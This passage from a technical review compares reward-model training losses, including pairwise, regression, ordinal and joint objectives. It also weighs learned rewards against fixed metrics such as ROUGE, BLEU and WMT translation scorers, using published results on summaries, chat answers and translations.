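$$L = -\log\sigma\bigl(f(x,y^{+})\bigr)-\log\bigl(1-\sigma(f(x,y^{-}))\bigr)$$

The reward is f, the log-odds that the output wins a comparison. Adding a constant to f changes this loss, so the level of f is no longer arbitrary, but it still does not measure absolute quality. Every prompt has as many winners as losers, so the best of several poor answers gets a high score. The method also does not account for the quality of the output on the other side of the comparison. This does little harm if outputs are paired at random, but a good output compared only with excellent ones would get a low score.

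Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs, using answers from six language models to prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. An existing reward model labelled the pairs, with errors more likely when the two answers were close in score. The new reward models were small networks or, for the classifier only, decision trees, and took fixed vectors representing the texts as input. Each new model then selected the answer it rated highest out of 500, and the existing reward model scored that answer.

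The classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry, and did so at every size from 5,000 to 40,000 pairs in the tests that varied the amount of data. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but human labels probably have a higher error rate. If each pair has a right answer and people err independently, the 65% to 80% agreement between researchers in the OpenAI project on summaries implies error rates of about 23% to 11%.

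The simulated labels followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, apart from a scaling factor. The classifiers did better even though these conditions favored the Bradley-Terry reward model, which suggests that classifiers handle noisy data better. But the experiment included no cyclic preferences and no groups of raters with different tastes, so it can't show whether classifiers handle those better too. It also didn't train a generator on the rewards, a use for which the size of the gaps between rewards would matter.

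## Experiments that compare regression with pairwise preferences

Three groups of researchers have each trained the same reward model with a regression loss and with a pairwise loss. Regression worked better for translation, and the pairwise loss worked slightly better for summarisation. For chat answers, the result depended on which pairwise loss the researchers used.

| Study | Task | Source of the preferences | Labels for regression | Labels for the pairwise loss |
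|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreutzer and colleagues | Translation | A separate group of raters | 800 rated translations | 400 pairs |
| Böhm and colleagues | Summarisation | Computed from the ratings | 1,600 rated summaries | Up to 3,200 pairs |
| Wang and colleagues | Chat answers | The same raters, after rating | About 20,000 rated answers | 6,766 pairs |

### Translations judged by two groups of students

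Kreutzer and colleagues trained a regression model on one group's ratings of translations and a pairwise model on a second group's choices between the same translations. They trained the pairwise model to predict the share of raters who chose each translation.

The researchers correlated each model's scores on the 1,314 test translations with the rate of edits needed to match the reference, so a more negative correlation is better. They also trained models on simulated judgements computed from BLEU to test learning without human error.

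| Loss | Simulated judgements | Human judgements | Most consistent raters only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | −0.26 | −0.22 | −0.23 |
| Pairwise | −0.13 | −0.13 | −0.13 |

Regression's lead is probably real, because chance typically moves a correlation by about 0.03 with this many test translations, but all the correlations are weak. Careless raters can't be the main cause of the lead, because it was even larger with simulated judgements.

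The way the researchers simulated preferences may partly explain this result. They set the probability of preferring one translation to σ(B₁ − B₂), where B₁ and B₂ are the translations' BLEU scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores of 0.4 and 0.2 give a probability of 55%, and even scores of 1 and 0 give only 73%. Targets this close to 50% do little to separate the two translations' rewards. The models trained on human judgements also learned from the 90,000 auxiliary translations with BLEU scores. If the pairwise model's auxiliary targets came from the same formula, most of its training examples had this weakness too.

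Kreutzer and colleagues next used the reward models to adapt a German-English translation system to TED talks. The system had already learned from 5.9 million sentence pairs from other kinds of text. It generated five translations of each sentence, and training raised the probability of those with a high predicted reward.

| Training signal | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None (the original system) | 27.0 |
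| The 800 rated translations, without a reward model | 27.5 |
| Pairwise reward model | 27.8 |
| Regression reward model | 28.1 |
| A variant of BLEU, computed from references | 32.5 |

Both reward models did better than using the ratings directly, since they could score any number of new translations. Regression's 0.3-point lead was statistically significant and large relative to the variation between training runs, but small compared with the gain from a reward that used references.

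Both of these tests measure similarity to a reference, and the regression model had learned to predict BLEU scores directly from the auxiliary data. It could therefore do well on both tests without capturing human judgement any better. The researchers didn't ask people to rate the new translations.

### Summaries with pairs made from the ratings

Böhm and colleagues derived their pairs from the ratings, so both losses used the same human judgements. They tried three encoders to turn text into vectors: a convolutional network on top of word vectors, trained for the task, PMeans (which combines several kinds of average of the word vectors), and BERT. They combined each encoder with the small network that takes the joined article and summary vectors as input and, separately, with the SimRed formula. The table gives Spearman correlations with human ratings of summaries not used in training.

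| Design | Encoder | Regression | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined vectors | Convolutional | 0.311 | 0.318 |
| Joined vectors | PMeans | 0.313 | 0.354 |
| Joined vectors | BERT | 0.487 | 0.505 |
| SimRed | Convolutional | 0.340 | 0.396 |
| SimRed | PMeans | 0.354 | 0.370 |
| SimRed | BERT | 0.266 | 0.325 |

The pairwise loss gave a higher correlation than regression in all six rows, by 0.03 on average. Replacing the convolutional encoder with BERT in the joined-vector design raised the correlation by 0.18 with regression and 0.19 with the pairwise loss, more than five times the average gain from switching losses. BERT was the best encoder for the joined-vector design but the worst for the SimRed design.

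For the best design, the pairwise loss improved on regression by only 0.018. Böhm and colleagues report that the pairwise model of this design was significantly better than all the models of other designs, but they don't claim this for the regression model. Of the summaries that the pairwise model picked as good, 55.6% were good, compared with 54.4% for regression.

Böhm and colleagues say the pairwise loss did better because it directly trains the model to put summaries in the right order. That explanation fits their choice of measure, Spearman's correlation, which depends only on order. Pearson's correlation also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, and on that measure regression was ahead in two of the six rows.

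### Chat answers with both kinds of label

HelpSteer2-Preference has both ratings and stated preferences for the same answers, so Wang and colleagues could train Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on each and compare the results on RewardBench.

*RewardBench* (2024) is a set of prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. A reward model gets a pair right if it gives the better answer the higher score, so guessing scores 50%. The 2,985 pairs fall into four categories, and the overall score is the average of the four category scores. Chat compares good answers with bad ones, Chat-Hard compares great answers with good ones, Safety compares refusing an unsafe request with complying, and Reasoning compares correct mathematics and code with incorrect versions.

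| Training | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 | 93.0 |
| Basic pairwise loss | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 | 91.5 |
| Margin loss | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 | 91.5 |
| Scaled loss | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 | 92.7 |
| Regression, then scaled loss | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 | 93.7 |

Regression beat the basic pairwise loss by 1.5 points, mostly because it scored higher on Chat-Hard and Safety. Weighting each pair by the strength of the preference closed most of that gap. Wang and colleagues concluded that the choice between ratings and preferences matters little as long as training uses all the information in the labels.

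Training on ratings first and preferences afterwards gave the best result. The reverse order gave 92.2, lower than regression alone. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model trained on preferences starts the regression stage with scores far outside the 0 to 4 range of the ratings, so its initial errors are very large.

The smaller differences in the table are not reliable. For a model that gets 93% of 2,985 pairs right, the standard error is about half a point. The researchers also tried three learning rates for each method, tested up to four saved versions of the model from each run, and reported the version with the highest RewardBench score. The 0.3-point gap between regression and the scaled loss could easily be due to chance, but the 1.5-point gap between regression and the basic loss is more convincing.

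### How much RewardBench can show

GPT-4 decided which answer was better in parts of RewardBench's Chat-Hard category. On those parts, Wang and colleagues' final model trailed Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B by 11 to 19 points, but it trailed by no more than 2.2 points where people had supplied the labels. The Skywork model's training data probably included GPT-4 judgements.

Benchmark prompts may also overlap with training data. The maintainers of RewardBench found 42 prompts in HelpSteer2-Preference that shared at least seven consecutive words with RewardBench prompts, though often these were just a stock opening. Training without those 42 prompts lowered the best score from 93.7 to 93.3. In 2026, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reported a second average that excluded RewardBench because of known contamination.

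*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse generators.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one right answer above three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 93.8 on the original and 75.8 on the new test. The best model in the paper reached 84.1 overall but only 66.3 on following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u".

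One of the six categories consists of questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers.

Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers to questions in mathematics, coding and other subjects. The models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose. The scores were much worse at predicting how well a reward model would work for training a generator. In experiments with 17 reward models, those scoring from about 50 to 69 produced similarly good generators, provided they suited the training setup. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped because they came from a different base model than the generator.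 A one-point lead for either loss on RewardBench is therefore weak evidence that it would produce a better generator.

### Why the results differ

Pairs computed from ratings contain no new information, so Böhm and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing the loss alone. In a similar check, Wang and colleagues continued training their regression model, which scored 93.0, on pairs derived from the same ratings. This left the score at 92.9, whereas training on preferences that raters had stated directly raised it to 93.7. The source of the pairs also mattered when they trained a chat model on the pairs directly, without a reward model. The chat model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic test judged by GPT-4, was 38.1% before training, 32.6% after training on derived pairs and 40.4% after training on stated preferences.

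Regression had more data to learn from in two of the studies. Kreutzer and colleagues had two rated translations for every pair. Wang and colleagues used the same answers for both methods but discarded pairs in which raters had no clear preference, while regression could still learn from the ratings of those answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), regression beat Bradley-Terry by a large margin across a pool of base models, but the gap was much smaller for the stronger ones. This agrees with the near-tie Wang and colleagues found with a 70-billion-parameter model, and suggests that weaker models benefit more from the extra information in ratings.

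Preference strength explains much of the difference between the pairwise losses in Wang and colleagues' study, but it can't explain the other two results. Kreutzer and colleagues' pairwise targets reflected how many raters agreed, but regression still did better. In Böhm and colleagues' study, the pairwise loss did better even though the pairs didn't record how far apart the two ratings were. Rater reliability is not an obvious explanation either, since the students' ratings and preferences were about equally reliable before any filtering.

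Differences between the tests probably explain part of the disagreement. A pairwise loss allows all the scores for one input to shift by an arbitrary constant. This doesn't affect RewardBench, which compares only answers to the same prompt, but it can affect Kreutzer and colleagues' correlation, which pooled translations of different sentences. Suppose a model scores two translations of one sentence 5 and 4, and scores two translations of another sentence, matching the first two in quality, 1 and 0. It has ordered both pairs correctly, but the pooled ranking puts the worse translation of the first sentence above the better translation of the second. Regression discourages such shifts because it trains the model to match the ratings themselves.

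The same problem could have affected the training of the translation system, because the researchers subtracted a running average of rewards over all sentences. The pairwise model might have come closer to regression if they had subtracted a separate average for each sentence.

### Training on ratings and preferences together

Wang and colleagues combined the two signals in sequence, with a single output for both. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained on both at once. Their model computes one vector for the prompt and answer and passes it to two output layers. One produces a preference score r, and the other predicts a rating r_k for each of K attributes, such as helpfulness or coherence. The loss for one pair and one rated answer is

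$$L = -\log\sigma\bigl(r(x,y^{+})-r(x,y^{-})\bigr)+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(r_k(x',y')-h_k\bigr)^2$$

where h_k is the given rating for attribute k. The rated answer y′ can belong to a different prompt x′, and even to a different dataset. Because the outputs are separate, the predicted ratings can stay on their original scale while the preference score moves freely.

In theory, joint training reduces the error in estimating the vectors because both kinds of label provide information about them. The mathematical argument holds for large samples and assumes that one set of vectors suits both tasks. The table shows RewardBench scores for Gemma-2B-it, a model with 2 billion parameters.

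| Training data | Preference score, trained alone | Preference score, trained jointly | Ratings, trained alone | Ratings, trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 pairs and HelpSteer2 ratings | 64.2 | 71.0 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| 400,000 pairs and UltraFeedback ratings | 68.2 | 72.8 | 50.6 | 63.6 |

These gains are large, but the jointly trained models were also trained on more data. Adding 20,000 carefully rated answers to 40,000 pairs might improve the model whichever loss is used. A fairer comparison would convert those ratings into additional pairs and train the pairwise model on all the pairs. The rating models were also weak to begin with, in one case no better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues scored answers with the plain average of all the attributes, which for HelpSteer2 gives verbosity as much weight as correctness. Wang and colleagues had got better results from helpfulness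 alone than from five attributes, even though they chose the weights for the five attributes based on RewardBench scores.

One of Zhang and colleagues' experiments controlled for the additional texts by keeping only ratings of answers already in the preference data, so the joint model gained new labels but no new answers. It still selected better answers than the model trained on preferences alone. However, a larger reward model judged the answers, rather than people.

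The paper also reports that a joint model with 7 billion parameters scored 89.0, compared with 88.8 for a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same ratings. The smaller model had also learned from 40,000 preference pairs. Wang and colleagues' regression model, built on a newer 70-billion-parameter base, had already reached 93.0.

### Preferences over ordinal scores

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* combines preferences with absolute quality in a single output. The language model gives a probability to each whole-number score from 1 to 9. If p₁ and p₂ are the distributions for two answers, the probability that the first is better is

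$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sum_{s=1}^{9}p_1(s)\sum_{t<s}p_2(t)$$

Suppose the preferred answer has equal chances of scoring 7 or 5, and the other has equal chances of scoring 6 or 4. A 7 is higher than both of the other answer's possible scores, while a 5 is higher only than the 4, so the probability that the preferred answer scores higher is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability. The final reward is the average score under the model's distribution.

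Preferences alone don't determine where on the scale a pair belongs, so the researchers added labels of "bad" (1 to 3), "normal" (4 to 6) and "good" (7 to 9). If the preferred answer is good and the other is normal, training moves each answer's probabilities into its range as well as putting the two in the right order.

On the same 32-billion-parameter model, replacing the ordinal loss with Bradley-Terry lowered benchmark scores by 1.1 to 2.1 points. Across four model sizes, the quality labels raised the average of three newer benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 points but lowered RewardBench scores by 0.2 to 2.4. The researchers suspected errors in the labels, which an AI system had assigned with only light human correction.

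They tested this explanation on role-playing conversations, with 31,000 training examples and more careful manual labels. The score below averages four measures of how well each model ranks the answers.

| Method | Role-play data only | With general preference data added |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 63.5 | 66.3 |
| Bradley-Terry with margin | 64.2 | 67.9 |
| Ordinal loss | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Ordinal loss with quality labels | 65.4 | 70.2 |

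The ordinal loss was barely better than Bradley-Terry with a margin, whereas the quality labels added 1.1 and 2.1 points. Part of that gain comes from the choice of measures, since three of the four test whether the highest- or lowest-ranked answers have the right quality label. On the fourth, the share of pairs in the right order, the labels added 0.8 and 1.4 points.

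## Agreement with human ratings compared with ROUGE and other fixed metrics

Switching from a fixed metric to a learned reward made a large difference in Böhm and colleagues' experiments, while the choice of loss mattered little. The table compares both kinds of score with human ratings of the same 2,500 news summaries.

| Score | Reads a reference? | Spearman | Pearson | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
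| ROUGE-1 | Yes | 0.290 | 0.304 | 0.392 | 0.428 |
| ROUGE-2 | Yes | 0.259 | 0.278 | 0.408 | 0.444 |
| BLEU, runs of up to three words | Yes | 0.317 | 0.312 | 0.409 | 0.444 |
| InferSent cosine | Yes | 0.329 | 0.339 | 0.417 | 0.460 |
| BERT cosine | Yes | 0.312 | 0.335 | 0.440 | 0.484 |
| Feature-based scorer | No | 0.177 | 0.189 | 0.271 | 0.306 |
| Learned reward | No | 0.505 | 0.531 | 0.556 | 0.608 |

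The two cosine scores measure how close a summary's vector is to the reference's. One uses vectors from BERT and the other uses vectors from InferSent, an older sentence encoder. The feature-based scorer is Peyrard and Gurevych's, without the features that need a reference. The learned reward is the BERT model with the pairwise loss.

Precision is the share of a score's picks that were good summaries, and recall is the share of the good summaries that it picked. Recall divided by precision is the number of picks per good summary, which is about 1.09 for the learned reward and for every fixed metric. That would follow if each score picked its top two summaries of every article, 1,000 in all, and about 915 summaries were good. Picking two of each article's five summaries at random would then give a precision of 0.37 and a recall of 0.40. ROUGE-1 is barely better than that, and the feature-based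 scorer is worse.

Summaries with the highest possible human rating had about the same average ROUGE-2 score as summaries with lower ratings, but the learned reward gave the top-rated ones higher scores.

### References among the rated summaries

One of the five summaries of each article is the reference itself. ROUGE, BLEU and the cosine measures compare it with itself and give it a perfect score, so they rank it first for every article, regardless of how people rated it.

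This can greatly change the correlation. If a metric orders the four machine summaries of an article at random, its Spearman correlation within the article still averages 0.5 when people always rate the reference best, and −0.5 when they always rate it worst. A metric that ordered the machine summaries perfectly would have a correlation of only 0.7 if people ranked the reference third, and 0 if they ranked it last.

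The raters apparently did not always rate the reference as good. If they had, and if one of ROUGE-1's two picks was always the reference, its precision would have been at least 0.5. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) later found serious faults in references from the same news dataset, CNN/DailyMail. Their raters gave the references an average of 5.54 out of 7 and the first three sentences of the article 6.23. The researchers read 20 cases in which a rater had strongly preferred the opening sentences. In 13 of them the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it added information that was not in the article. The references were originally highlights on news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline. Böhm and colleagues' raters did not have to check summaries against the article, so added information may have lowered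 the references' ratings less in their data.

ROUGE-1's figure of 0.290 therefore reflects both how well it orders machine summaries and how highly people rated the references. Only the ordering of machine summaries matters in training, because a generator's output is almost never identical to the reference. ROUGE might do better or worse on machine summaries alone.

The same four systems generated the machine summaries used for training and testing, so the learned reward may have gained an advantage over fixed metrics by recognising a system's style and predicting its usual rating. This would not help it score summaries from a new system.

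Böhm and colleagues tested on a fifth of the data at a time, but they do not say whether they kept all five summaries of an article in the same fifth. If they had shuffled the summaries individually, about 98% of the test summaries would have shared an article with at least one training summary, and the model could have learned which articles tend to get high ratings. They probably kept each article's summaries together, because their definition of a good summary depends on its rank among all five.

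### OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries

Stiennon and colleagues ran the 2020 OpenAI project whose data Gooding and Mansoor later used. They worked with Reddit posts, about two thirds of them on relationships, and used the posters' own short summaries as references. Raters made 64,832 comparisons, each between two summaries of the same post.

To build the reward model, the researchers added a scoring layer to a language model of 1.3 or 6.7 billion parameters, already trained to write summaries like the references, and trained it for one pass with the pairwise loss. The reward model takes the post and the summary as input, but no reference. In tests with models of up to 13 billion parameters, doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy on new comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

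In an earlier OpenAI project, raters had liked summaries that the researchers considered poor, so Stiennon and colleagues supervised their raters closely. New raters took paid training, in which they sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept only those who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. Before reading a post, raters wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss afterward. They then stated their preference on a nine-point scale. The researchers measured agreement using a shared pool that supplied 10% to 20% of each rater's questions, and dismissed the weakest raters.

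On pairs of summaries from one model, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Across the training data, two raters agreed on 72% of pairs. Taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected one label per pair so that it could cover more pairs. The reward model was more accurate when its training data included the labels that raters were unsure about, and leaving out the raters who agreed less often didn't improve it.

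The next table shows how often a single rater's choice of summary matched another rater's choice, the summary that the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored higher, the one with the higher ROUGE score, and the longer one.

| Source of both summaries | Another rater | Reward model | ROUGE | Longer summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B model trained on references, Reddit | 68.6% | 70.8% | 57.7% | 54.4% |
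| 6.7B model trained on references, Reddit | 70.8% | 69.7% | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| 6.7B model trained on the reward, Reddit | 60.4% | 62.3% | 49.9% | 55.8% |
| 6.7B model trained on references, news | 66.9% | 66.5% | 55.2% | 62.4% |

This test is stricter than the one Böhm and colleagues used because both summaries in a pair come from the same model with the same settings, so a scorer can't do well by identifying the better system. The standard errors are about 1 to 2 points for the automatic scores and up to 6 points for agreement between raters.

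On summaries from the generator trained on the reward, ROUGE predicted raters' choices no better than chance. Raters also agreed with each other less often on these summaries, perhaps because the summaries were closer in quality. The reward model still matched 62.3% of the raters' choices, even though training had already pushed the generator towards summaries that the reward model scored highly.

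ROUGE is a weak baseline. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) points out that Stiennon and colleagues did not test metrics that compare meaning rather than wording, although several existed by then. The cosine measures in Böhm and colleagues' study were only slightly better than ROUGE, so simple metrics of this kind might not have changed the result much. Metrics fitted to human ratings would have been a harder test.

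### The preference for longer summaries

The reward model was never trained on news, yet it agreed with raters on news summaries about as often as they agreed with each other. This result is less impressive given that choosing the longer summary matched 62.4% of the raters' choices (last column of the table). That rule's improvement over the 50% expected from guessing was three quarters of the reward model's improvement. The reward model chose the longer news summary 64.7% of the time.

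A longer summary can cover more of the article, so favouring length is not always a mistake. To test whether the reward model favoured length too much, Stiennon and colleagues asked people to improve summaries with small edits. Other people then compared the original and edited versions without knowing which was which. When the edit made the summary longer, people preferred the edited version 88.6% of the time, and the reward model scored it higher 89.2% of the time. When the edit made the summary shorter, the figures were 76.2% for people and 66.0% for the reward model. (The paper's main text gives 76.4% and 62.6%.) The reward model therefore undervalued improvements that removed words.

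Other tests also gave mixed results. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model preferred the original 97.4% of the time, so it could detect errors like the one about the two boxers. But it preferred a post's title to the same title written twice only 58.4% of the time, whereas the smaller model did so 84.6% of the time. On a forum for embarrassing stories, where posters don't usually ask for advice, the smaller model preferred summaries with "What should I do?" added at the end about two thirds of the time. Requests for advice were common in the rest of its training data.

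### The ceiling set by disagreement between raters

Noise in the ratings limits the correlation that any scorer can reach. In the news data, where raters' errors vary as much as the summaries' true scores, perfect predictions would have a correlation of √(k/(k+1)) with the average of k ratings. The errors lower an imperfect scorer's correlation by the same factor, provided that they are independent of its scores:

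$$\mathrm{corr}(s,h)=\mathrm{corr}(s,t)\,\sqrt{\frac{k}{k+1}}$$

Here s is the automatic score, h is the average rating and t is the true score. The square root is 0.91 with five raters and 0.82 with two, and dividing a correlation by it corrects for noise in the ratings. Assuming five raters, the learned reward's Pearson correlation rises from 0.53 to 0.58 and ROUGE-1's from 0.30 to 0.33. Assuming two, the corrected values are 0.65 and 0.37.

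Noise in the human ratings lowers both correlations by the same factor, so it can't explain why ROUGE does worse. It also doesn't account for most of the learned reward's shortfall, since the learned reward explains only 34% to 42% of the variance in the true scores even after correcting for noise.

For comparisons, it is tempting to treat the agreement between two raters as the ceiling, but a scorer can exceed it. Suppose one summary in every pair is better and each rater independently chooses it with probability p. Two raters then agree with probability

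$$A=p^2+(1-p)^2$$

while a scorer that always chooses the better summary agrees with a rater with probability p. Agreement of 66.9% on news gives p = 0.79, so a perfect scorer would match 79% of the raters' choices.

The ceiling is lower if some pairs are harder than others. In the extreme case, raters are unanimous on 34% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. Two raters again agree 66.9% of the time, but now no scorer can do better than that, because half of the choices on the split pairs will always go against it. In general, the ceiling lies between A and

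$$\frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

The reward model's 66.5% on news could therefore be almost the best possible result or 12 points short of it.

Groups of raters give some idea of the highest agreement a metric could reach. For summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the majority choice of at least three people matched another rater's choice 74.4% of the time, compared with 70.8% for the reward model and 68.6% for a single person. So the reward model was roughly as good as one rater at predicting another's choice, but probably not as good as a small panel. On news, the panel's choice matched another rater's 74.5% of the time, though with a standard error of almost 7 points.

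### Newer scorers for summaries

Many developers now prompt a general language model to score summaries instead of fitting a reward model. Gehrmann compared the two approaches on SEAHORSE, a multilingual collection of more than 100,000 human judgements. The task was to decide whether the article supported everything in the summary. Every scorer received the article, and none needed a reference summary. A model fitted to SEAHORSE judgements reached a Pearson correlation of 0.59 with the raters, compared with at most 0.50 for the prompted language models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

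The fitted model was trained on the same kind of data and may have learned those raters' habits. Stronger language models have also appeared since. GPT-5 and Gemini agreed with each other on 89% of summaries, whereas human raters agreed on 73%. The two models seem to apply a similar standard that differs somewhat from the raters', so averaging their scores would not remove the difference.

*LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 automatic metrics on seven datasets, with documents ranging from news stories to government reports. It measured agreement with human ratings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. ROUGE-L, which uses the longest sequence of words that two texts share in order, reached 0.55 on news. BLEU's correlation with human ratings of accuracy was −0.61 on scientific papers.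 BERTScore, which compares word vectors instead of exact words, had a τ of −0.46 on government reports.

The researchers also prompted three open language models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, to rate each summary and explain the rating. They gave the models the source but no reference, and did not fit them to human ratings. The models' best τ on news was 0.76 for fluency and 0.67 for coherence. The best conventional metric for language quality, a readability formula, reached 0.53.

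These values are probably for whole systems, so they are not comparable with Böhm and colleagues' correlations for individual outputs. In a new set of patent summaries, the language models reached a τ of 1.0 for coverage. Noisy human ratings would make that almost impossible across 180 separate summaries, but it is much easier across the averages of the six systems that wrote them. If the results for long documents are also system averages, they cover only 12 systems, and chance alone would typically move τ by about 0.2.

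The negative values are still concerning, because fixed metrics are supposed to work best on system averages. Nguyen and colleagues also cite findings that people preferred GPT-3's summaries to those of earlier systems, although GPT-3's ROUGE scores were much lower. In the patent data, systems that copied long passages from the source had high ROUGE scores, but people found their summaries unclear.

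### Long answers to general requests

Fixed metrics do much better on chatbot answers when the references are good. *BLEUBERI* compared several scorers with users' choices between two answers to each of 889 prompts.

| Scorer | Reads a reference? | Agreement with users |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answer | No | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B | Yes | 60.9% |
| BLEU, five references | Yes | 74.2% |
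| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | No | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | No | 77.6% |

The introduction to *BLEUBERI* gives 75.6% for the larger reward model, but BLEU is close behind whichever figure is used. The standard error with this many prompts is about 1.5 points. ROUGE-L and BERTScore did about as well as BLEU when all three used a single reference.

This is consistent with ROUGE's 50% to 58% on summaries, because the chatbot answers in a pair usually came from different models, which often made the better one easier to identify. Agreement also depended on the quality and length of the references. One reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o was enough for agreement above 72%, while references from a very small model were less useful than choosing the longer answer. With references from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were on average 4.5 times as long as the answers, agreement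 fell to 69.5%, probably because so many of their word sequences appeared in neither answer.

A good reference can also supply facts that a reward model lacks. When one user asked for the world's population in 2000, the reference gave 6.1 billion, and BLEU scored the answer with that figure higher. Putting BLEU and a reward model's scores on the same scale and averaging them gave higher agreement with human ratings than either alone, so their errors must partly differ.

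Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, trained PrefBERT, a model with 150 million parameters. Its input is the reference followed by the answer, without the prompt. They fitted it by regression to about 19,000 answers with ratings from 1 to 5, rescaled to between 0 and 1. PrefBERT is a reward model in that it learned from ratings, but it needs a reference. Without the prompt, it can detect that an answer is off topic or too long only by comparing it with the reference.

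The main example is a request to respond in 66 words to a petition to save the television series *The Exorcist*. Human raters gave a 688-word answer a 1 and a 58-word answer a 4.

| Scorer | Reads a reference? | 688-word answer | 58-word answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | Yes | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| BERTScore | Yes | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| GRM-LLaMA-3B | No | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| PrefBERT | Yes | 0.45 | 0.82 |

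GRM-LLaMA-3B, a reward model trained on preferences, scored the far longer answer higher even though its input, unlike PrefBERT's, included the prompt's 66-word limit. The same bias appeared when Li and colleagues trained generators on the two rewards, with answers averaging 710 words for GRM-LLaMA-3B and 258 for PrefBERT. GPT-4, as a judge, rated the two generators almost equally, but human raters clearly preferred the shorter answers, so an automatic judge's ratings can fail to reveal a reward model's length bias. Li and colleagues do not report how well PrefBERT's scores correlate with human ratings of new answers. Their evidence that it agrees with people better than ROUGE does is this one example and the quality of the generators they trained with it.

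## Translation quality scores with and without a reference

Machine translation offers the best test of how much a scorer gains from a reference, because scorers with and without one are judged against the same human ratings every year. WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, runs a contest between translation systems and has people rate the entries. A second contest uses those ratings to judge automatic scorers. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes a round in which 48 scorers rated the output of about 20 translation systems for each language pair. Of the 16 pairs, 14 had references by professional translators.

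### How people rate the translations

In a direct assessment, the older WMT scheme, a rater reads a translation and scores it from 0 to 100. In the newer schemes, MQM and ESA, raters mark errors. MQM raters give each error a category and a severity, and the severity determines the penalty. ESA raters mark errors as minor or major, without categories, and then set the overall score on a slider, where 0 means "broken", 33 "flawed", 66 "good" and 100 "perfect". A paragraph with one major and two minor errors generally loses 7 points under MQM (5 + 1 + 1), however long it is. An ESA rater who marks the same three errors may still rate the paragraph "good".

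WMT25 used MQM for two language pairs and ESA for the other 14. To save effort, the organisers had people rate only the half of the inputs on which the systems' translations differed most. They measured the differences with chrF, a fixed metric that compares runs of characters with a reference, which may have given chrF a small advantage as a scorer.

Single ratings of translations are very noisy. For *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on Tencent's translation models, ten professional annotators each scored the same 651 translations from 0 to 100. The ten scores for each translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points. Experts then revised the scores and averaged them to decide which of two translations was better. Individual annotators agreed with these decisions only 54.7% of the time on average, even though the averages included their own scores.

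### Agreement on segments and on systems

WMT calls each piece of source text a segment, and in 2025 most segments were as long as a paragraph. The segment-level measure compares only translations of the same segment, so a scorer gets no credit for knowing which texts are hard to translate. It is

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{\text{pairs in the right order}+\text{ties that scorer and rater share}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

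Suppose a rater gives three translations 90, 90 and 60, and a scorer gives them 0.82, 0.80 and 0.70. The scorer puts two pairs in the right order but misses the tie. Scores with many decimals are almost never exactly equal, so WMT finds the best threshold for each scorer and treats any smaller gap between two scores as a tie. With a threshold of 0.05, this scorer gets all three pairs right.

For whole systems, researchers once used Pearson's correlation, which a single unusually good or bad system can distort. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) describes the move from there to pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that a scorer puts in the same order as people do, and then to soft pairwise accuracy (SPA):

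$$\text{SPA}=1-\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\bigl|p^{h}_{ij}-p^{m}_{ij}\bigr|$$

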